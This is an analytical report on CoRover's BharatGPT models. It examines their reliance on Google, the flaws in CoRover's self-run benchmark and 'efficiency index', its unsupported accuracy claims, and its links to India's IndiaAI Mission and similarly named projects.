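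How much control a company keeps in a collaboration depends on what its partner provides. Gemma 4 comes as a file that CoRover can keep, and the Apache 2.0 licence on BharatGPT-Instruct grants irrevocable copyright permission. CoRover could therefore move the model from Google Cloud to an Indian data centre.

CoRover reaches Gemini and Google's speech and translation services through Google's servers. If it lost access, it would have to find replacements and adapt its platform to them, though Bhashini might cover some of the language work. This dependence on Google's servers is a more immediate weakness than Gemma's foreign origin.

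Even with a downloaded copy of Gemma, CoRover can't inspect all of Google's training data to find the causes of the model's faults, though it can correct some of them through fine-tuning. It also still depends on Google to release a successor.

### CoRover's benchmark

CoRover argues that models designed for India can compete with larger ones. Its main evidence is *Small Model, Big Impact*, which it published in April 2026. The company tested BharatGPT-3B-Indic and Mini alongside Google's Gemma 2B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 1.7B, Sarvam 30B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 15 standard tasks and a set of retrieval tests. It called the evaluation "independent", but according to the disclaimer, the authors did the testing themselves. GPT-4o mini was nearly two years old by then, and OpenAI had since released much stronger models.

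CoRover reported the highest average for its 3B model. That model scored 78.7 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and 75.7 on PIQA, which requires choosing between two ways to do an everyday task. It scored 73.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 79.8 on BBQ, a test of social bias. These scores are well above chance, so the model has real ability. But all four tests are in English, so they don't measure how well it handles languages like Tamil or Marathi, which is the main reason to buy it.

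For Mini, CoRover emphasised an "efficiency index":

*efficiency index = average score ÷ billions of parameters*

Multiplying the index by the model's size recovers the average score.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Index | Implied average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BharatGPT Mini | 0.5 | 64.6 | about 32 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.7 | 32.0 | about 54 |
| Sarvam 30B | 30 | 1.7 | about 51 |

Mini ranks first on the index but has by far the lowest average of the three. Using its more exact size of 534 million parameters raises that average only to about 34.

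An average of 32 may be little better than guessing. CoRover names five of the tasks: the four above and ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent on BoolQ, PIQA and ToxiGen, 33 on BBQ and 25 on ARC-Easy, an average of about 42. If the other ten tasks all offered four choices, guessing would average about 31 across all 15. If some required written answers, guessing would average less, so Mini may have done somewhat better than chance.

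The index also favors small models almost regardless of ability. A program with ten million parameters that averaged 31 by guessing would have an index of 3,100, while a 30-billion-parameter model with perfect scores would get 3.3. Sarvam 30B's low average is also suspicious, because a model of its size should normally beat one with 1.7 billion parameters. The test setup may have suited some models badly, and CoRover itself warns that prompt format and configuration can change the scores.

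Mini's retrieval results look better, with 100 per cent "Top-K Accuracy" and 88.75 per cent "Context Precision". CoRover concludes that Mini has "near-zero hallucination" when it answers from documents. But these measures normally assess whether the software found the right passage and how much of what it found was relevant, so a model could score well on both and still give a wrong answer from the right passage.

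CoRover's sample code for mini-Indic suggests that the model's output needs close checking. The code instructs the model not to generate advertisements, then rejects replies that contain phrases such as "affordable price point". It also substitutes an apology for many replies that repeat themselves, run past 40 words or end in "because". Such checks are sensible for a tiny model, but they are hard to reconcile with CoRover's talk of "world-class AI".

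### Outside tests and the 90 per cent claim

No laboratory or public leaderboard appears to have published a systematic test of BharatGPT. One user, Rashmikant Dave, described trying the 3B model in *Running and testing / BharatGPT-3B-Indic*. He asked it to translate "I am a gujarati" into Gujarati, and it produced a sentence meaning "My name is Gujarati". Changing the instructions to mention Gujarati made no difference. A couple of sentences can't establish a model's quality, but this was an easy request in one of its advertised languages.

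Low use may explain the lack of testing. CoRover claimed more than 2,000 downloads within days of the 3B model's release, but Hugging Face later showed 62 downloads in a month.

The accuracy figure from the launch has even less evidence to support it. Analytics India Magazine reported CoRover's claim of 90 per cent and added that ChatGPT's accuracy had not been measured, although OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on many exams in March 2023. CoRover's product page says "Consistently above 90%", and Google Cloud's customer story gives 99 per cent for the company's assistants. None of these accounts describes the questions, the languages or who judged the answers. The figure could be the share of questions that an assistant matched to the right stored reply. If so, it might be accurate for PAi's prepared list, but it would not measure the accuracy of the answers BharatGPT writes.

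## CoRover's place in the IndiaAI Mission and among similar names

The only support from the IndiaAI Mission to CoRover that seems to be on public record is a place in a startup accelerator in Paris. BharatGPT is still easy to mistake for a national project, because CoRover has several links to the Indian government. Its website quotes Google DeepMind as calling the company the "IndiaAI Mission's deeptech startup", which could lead readers to infer that the Mission pays for BharatGPT or picked CoRover to build a model for the country.

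### How the Mission supports companies

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. The National Informatics Centre's *10 Indian AI Startups Selected for Global Accelerator in Paris* lists its seven parts: computing, innovation, datasets, applications, skills, startup financing and safe AI. Computing gets about 44 per cent of the budget. The innovation part, which funds Indian foundation models, gets 19 per cent and startup financing gets 18.7 per cent, according to Magzter's *BIG CHUNK OF INDIA AI MISSION FUND TO GO INTO AI COMPUTE*.

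Startups, researchers and public bodies can request GPUs through an online portal for around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour, Business Standard reported. The government pays 40 per cent of the cost for ordinary work and all of it for foundation-model projects, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. By July 2026 it had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported. That is an average of about 39,000 GPU-hours each, enough to run the 512 processors behind BharatGen's Param-1 for just over three days.

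The foundation-model programme is far more selective. The IT ministry invited proposals in January 2025 and had 506 by April, according to Jain and Thakur, who described the process in a 2026 white paper for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. Experts first chose Sarvam, Soket AI, Gnani and Gan AI. In September they added BharatGen, Avataar AI, Fractal Analytics, Tech Mahindra, ZenteiQ, GenLoop, IntelliHealth and Shodh AI. The projects range from GenLoop's two-billion-parameter language models to an IntelliHealth model that looks for neurological disorders in brain signals. (Chariot, the developer of Chariot-1, was one of the first four teams, according to Prokerala. It is probably Gan AI under a new name.)

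The Paris accelerator, IndiaAI Startups Global, helps startups find customers and investors abroad. Ten firms spent a month online and three months at Station F, a startup campus, with mentors from the business school HEC Paris. HEC Paris' *IndiaAI Startups Global* describes CoRover as "Conversational AI powered by BharatGPT". The other nine firms include a drone company and a maker of virtual fitting rooms. The firms attended the VivaTech fair, where CoRover unveiled BharatGPT Mini, and pitched to investors on 2 July 2025. None of the ten is among the Mission's twelve model builders.

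DeepMind's phrase is accurate if it means only that CoRover took part in a Mission programme, but it would describe the drone company equally well.

### Whether CoRover applied to build a model

CoRover apparently wanted to be one of the model builders. In February 2025 Inc42's *Govt Receives 67 Proposals For Building AI Foundational Model*, citing The Indian Express, named it among the applicants, along with Sarvam and Ola's AI company Krutrim. But CoRover is not among the twelve names published in December 2025 by the Press Information Bureau, the government's news service. Neither CoRover nor Krutrim is on the February 2026 list that Agarwal and Jain used.

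The ministry does not seem to have explained why it did not select particular applicants. Dependence on a foreign model may not have been decisive, because Avataar, which adapted its video model from Alibaba's, was selected.

The government now has a longer list, but it has not made most of the names public. In July 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told parliament that the government had identified 20 proposals for support, 12 for large models and eight for small ones. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that his deputy repeated the total in August and added that applicants would keep the intellectual property. Both ministers gave only Sarvam, Gnani, BharatGen and Avataar as examples. CoRover could be among the unnamed proposals, but it advertises its government links and would probably have announced its selection.

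In February 2025 an official said that 20 of the 67 proposals received by then were for large language models, and CoRover's was reportedly one of those 20. These 20 applications are easy to confuse with the 20 selections of July 2026.

It is also unclear whether CoRover has used the Mission's GPUs. It could have applied, but the totals Jain and Thakur give, such as 47 startups and small businesses by January 2026, don't identify the users. Computing time alone would not make BharatGPT a Mission model, since the same portal had admitted 32 students.

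These distinctions could soon affect sales if officials steer critical departments towards domestic models. A buyer who mistook CoRover for one of the Mission's model builders would assume it had passed an expert review that it may have failed.

### Other links to the government

CoRover's most valuable link to the government may be its place on a list of AI suppliers. In July 2026 a division of the IT ministry chose CoRover, Tata Consultancy Services and four other companies from nearly 80 bidders, according to ANI's *MeitY Empowers 6 Tech Firms, Including TCS & CoRover, for AI Mission* (2026). For two years, with an option for a third, ministries, states and state-owned companies can hire the six for AI projects without a separate tender each time. The scheme is called the "Government AI Mission", which is easy to confuse with the IndiaAI Mission. It guarantees no orders and does not fund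 model development.

Bhashini, the ministry's translation programme, contributes technology to BharatGPT. CoRover says on its product page that the platform handles voice in more than 14 Indian languages and text in 22 "in partnership with" Bhashini. Part of that range may therefore come from a public service, so the platform's language count is a poor measure of what CoRover's own models can do. One of those models, BharatGPT-3B-Indic, covers 12 languages.

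The same page quotes Abhishek Singh, then head of the government's Digital India Corporation. After a demonstration, he predicted that BharatGPT would be "transformational for Conversational AI in India". Singh became chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission only after making this prediction.

Sabharwal has also had a small part in policy work. Jain and Thakur thank him, along with a government scientist and two professors, for advice, reviews and "inputs" to their white paper on foundation models. They add that the paper is not formal government policy and that its views are not necessarily those of the reviewers, so it is not evidence of what Sabharwal thinks.

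Jain and Thakur argue that India should build its own foundation models, because foreign ones under-represent Indian languages and any bias in a model carries over into the products built on it. They support shared public computers and datasets, which let startups and universities train models they could not otherwise afford. They propose that developers use large general models as the base for small ones in fields such as farming and health. They also want tests for Indian languages and particular uses, and clearer responsibility at each step from the model's developer to the company that deploys it. On copyright, they describe a government committee's proposal under which developers could train on any content they can lawfully access but would have to pay royalties once they sell the result.

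In the white paper, Jain and Thakur discuss BharatGPT under private-sector work, alongside the software company Zoho's models and separately from government-coordinated efforts. Sabharwal presumably had a chance to correct this if it was wrong.

### Four projects with similar names

In December 2023, the month CoRover launched BharatGPT, Akash Ambani of the telecoms company Reliance Jio said at an IIT Bombay festival that Jio was working with the institute on "Bharat GPT". Two months later, a "BharatGPT group" backed by Jio's parent company and eight of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) previewed a family of models called Hanooman. Free Press Journal's *What Is Mukesh Ambani's Reliance Backed ChatGPT 'Hanooman'?* quoted Ganesh Ramakrishnan of IIT Bombay, who now leads BharatGen, on the models' features. All three academic projects involve IIT Bombay, but CoRover does not appear to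 have had a part in any of them.

| Name | Who | When | What they released | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BharatGPT | CoRover | Launched December 2023 | A hosted platform, then the 3B, Mini and Instruct models | Mainly CoRover, as far as is public |
| Bharat GPT | Reliance Jio and IIT Bombay | Announced December 2023 | Apparently nothing under this name | Not stated, presumably Jio |
| BharatGPT group | Reliance, eight IITs | Previewed February 2024 | Hanooman, with four models planned for March 2024 | Reliance, with government support |
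| BharatGen | Consortium led by IIT Bombay | Launched 2024 | Param language models, plus speech and document models | Indian government |

CoRover applied to trademark the name BharatGPT in February 2023, ten months before Ambani's speech, and also filed for a patent, according to Inc42. CoRover does not appear to have announced that the trademark registry accepted the application, so its status is uncertain. Indian law generally bars marks that only describe a product, so the registry could object to one that combines the country's Hindi name with a common technical term.

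The similar names BharatGPT and BharatGen have apparently misled even specialists. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, published in The Batch by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, called CoRover's 3.2-billion-parameter BharatGPT "India's first government-funded multimodal model". (A multimodal model handles more than one kind of material, such as text and speech.) In March 2025 the Press Information Bureau had described BharatGen in almost the same words, as the world's first government-funded multimodal language model project. The Batch gave the size and the 12 languages of CoRover's model, so someone most likely attached BharatGen's description to it. No official statement seems to support the claim that the government funded BharatGPT.

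### "India's first large language model"

CoRover claimed at the launch that BharatGPT was India's first large language model, according to Inc42. Whether the claim is true depends on how one defines "first" and "large".

Indian researchers had been building language models for years. AI4Bharat, a group at IIT Madras, released IndicBART in 2021. It generated text in 11 Indian languages and had 244 million parameters, nearly half as many as BharatGPT Mini. If IndicBART is too small to count as a large language model, Mini may not count as one either.

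Among bigger models, the developer Abhinand Balachandran released Tamil-Llama, a Tamil version of Meta's Llama 2, in November 2023. Sarvam published OpenHathi, a Hindi model also based on Llama 2, in the same week that CoRover and Google launched BharatGPT. Ola's Krutrim followed within days. CoRover was using the BharatGPT name before most of these releases, so it can claim to have announced early. But its first downloadable model seems to have been BharatGPT-3B-Indic, a year later.

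The BharatGPT of 2023 was fine-tuned, so it does not qualify as the first model that Indians trained from scratch. It is more plausible that CoRover was among the first Indian companies to sell generative assistants to large Indian institutions. Its product page calls BharatGPT the only indigenous platform to offer video, voice and text in more than 14 Indian languages, but being the only one means less when the claim has so many conditions.

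### CoRover beside Sarvam and BharatGen

| | CoRover | Sarvam | BharatGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest released language model | About 5 billion parameters, judging by file size | 106 billion | About 17 billion |
| Training | Mostly fine-tuned, Mini unclear | Main models from scratch | Param-1 from scratch, Param2 probably |
| Mission money for models | None reported | At least 98.68 crore rupees in GPU subsidy | 989 crore rupees allocated |

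BharatGen trained Param-1 from scratch, so it could make choices that CoRover inherits from other developers. It designed the model's vocabulary around the structure of Indian words and drew a quarter of the training text from Indian-language sources. But Param-1 supports only Hindi and English, so a Tamil speaker would get more from a fine-tuned model that covers Tamil. Sarvam both trains models from scratch and fine-tunes existing ones. It fine-tuned its translation model, Sarvam-Translate, from Google's Gemma, according to Magzter.

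The models differ less in computation per token than in total size. Sarvam's two main models and BharatGen's Param2 use mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. Agarwal and Jain report that Sarvam's 30B model and Param2 each use about 2.4 billion parameters per token. These two models therefore need roughly as much computation per token as BharatGPT-3B-Indic, though much more memory. CoRover's efficiency index divided the Sarvam model's score by all 30 billion parameters. Dividing by the active 2.4 billion would raise the Sarvam model's index from 1.7 to about 21.

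The gap in public money is large. BharatGen was granted 989 crore rupees (about $110 million), roughly two-thirds of a September 2025 funding round, and most of it will go on computing, according to Palak Agarwal's *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost* (2025). The grant is about 80 times the annual revenue that Sabharwal reported for CoRover in 2023. Sarvam had received 98.68 crore of the first 112 crore or so in GPU subsidies, according to a news report reposted as *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the state could convert this subsidy into shares in Sarvam, at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

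The funding has produced capable models, though they don't match the best foreign ones. Sarvam's largest model scored 78.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge, it scored 11.2 with software tools, while Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7. Agarwal and Jain collected these figures in August 2026, and stronger foreign models have come out since.

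A survey covering eight areas found no standard results for ten of the Mission's twelve model builders. CoRover's benchmark has serious faults, but most of the publicly funded developers had published less.
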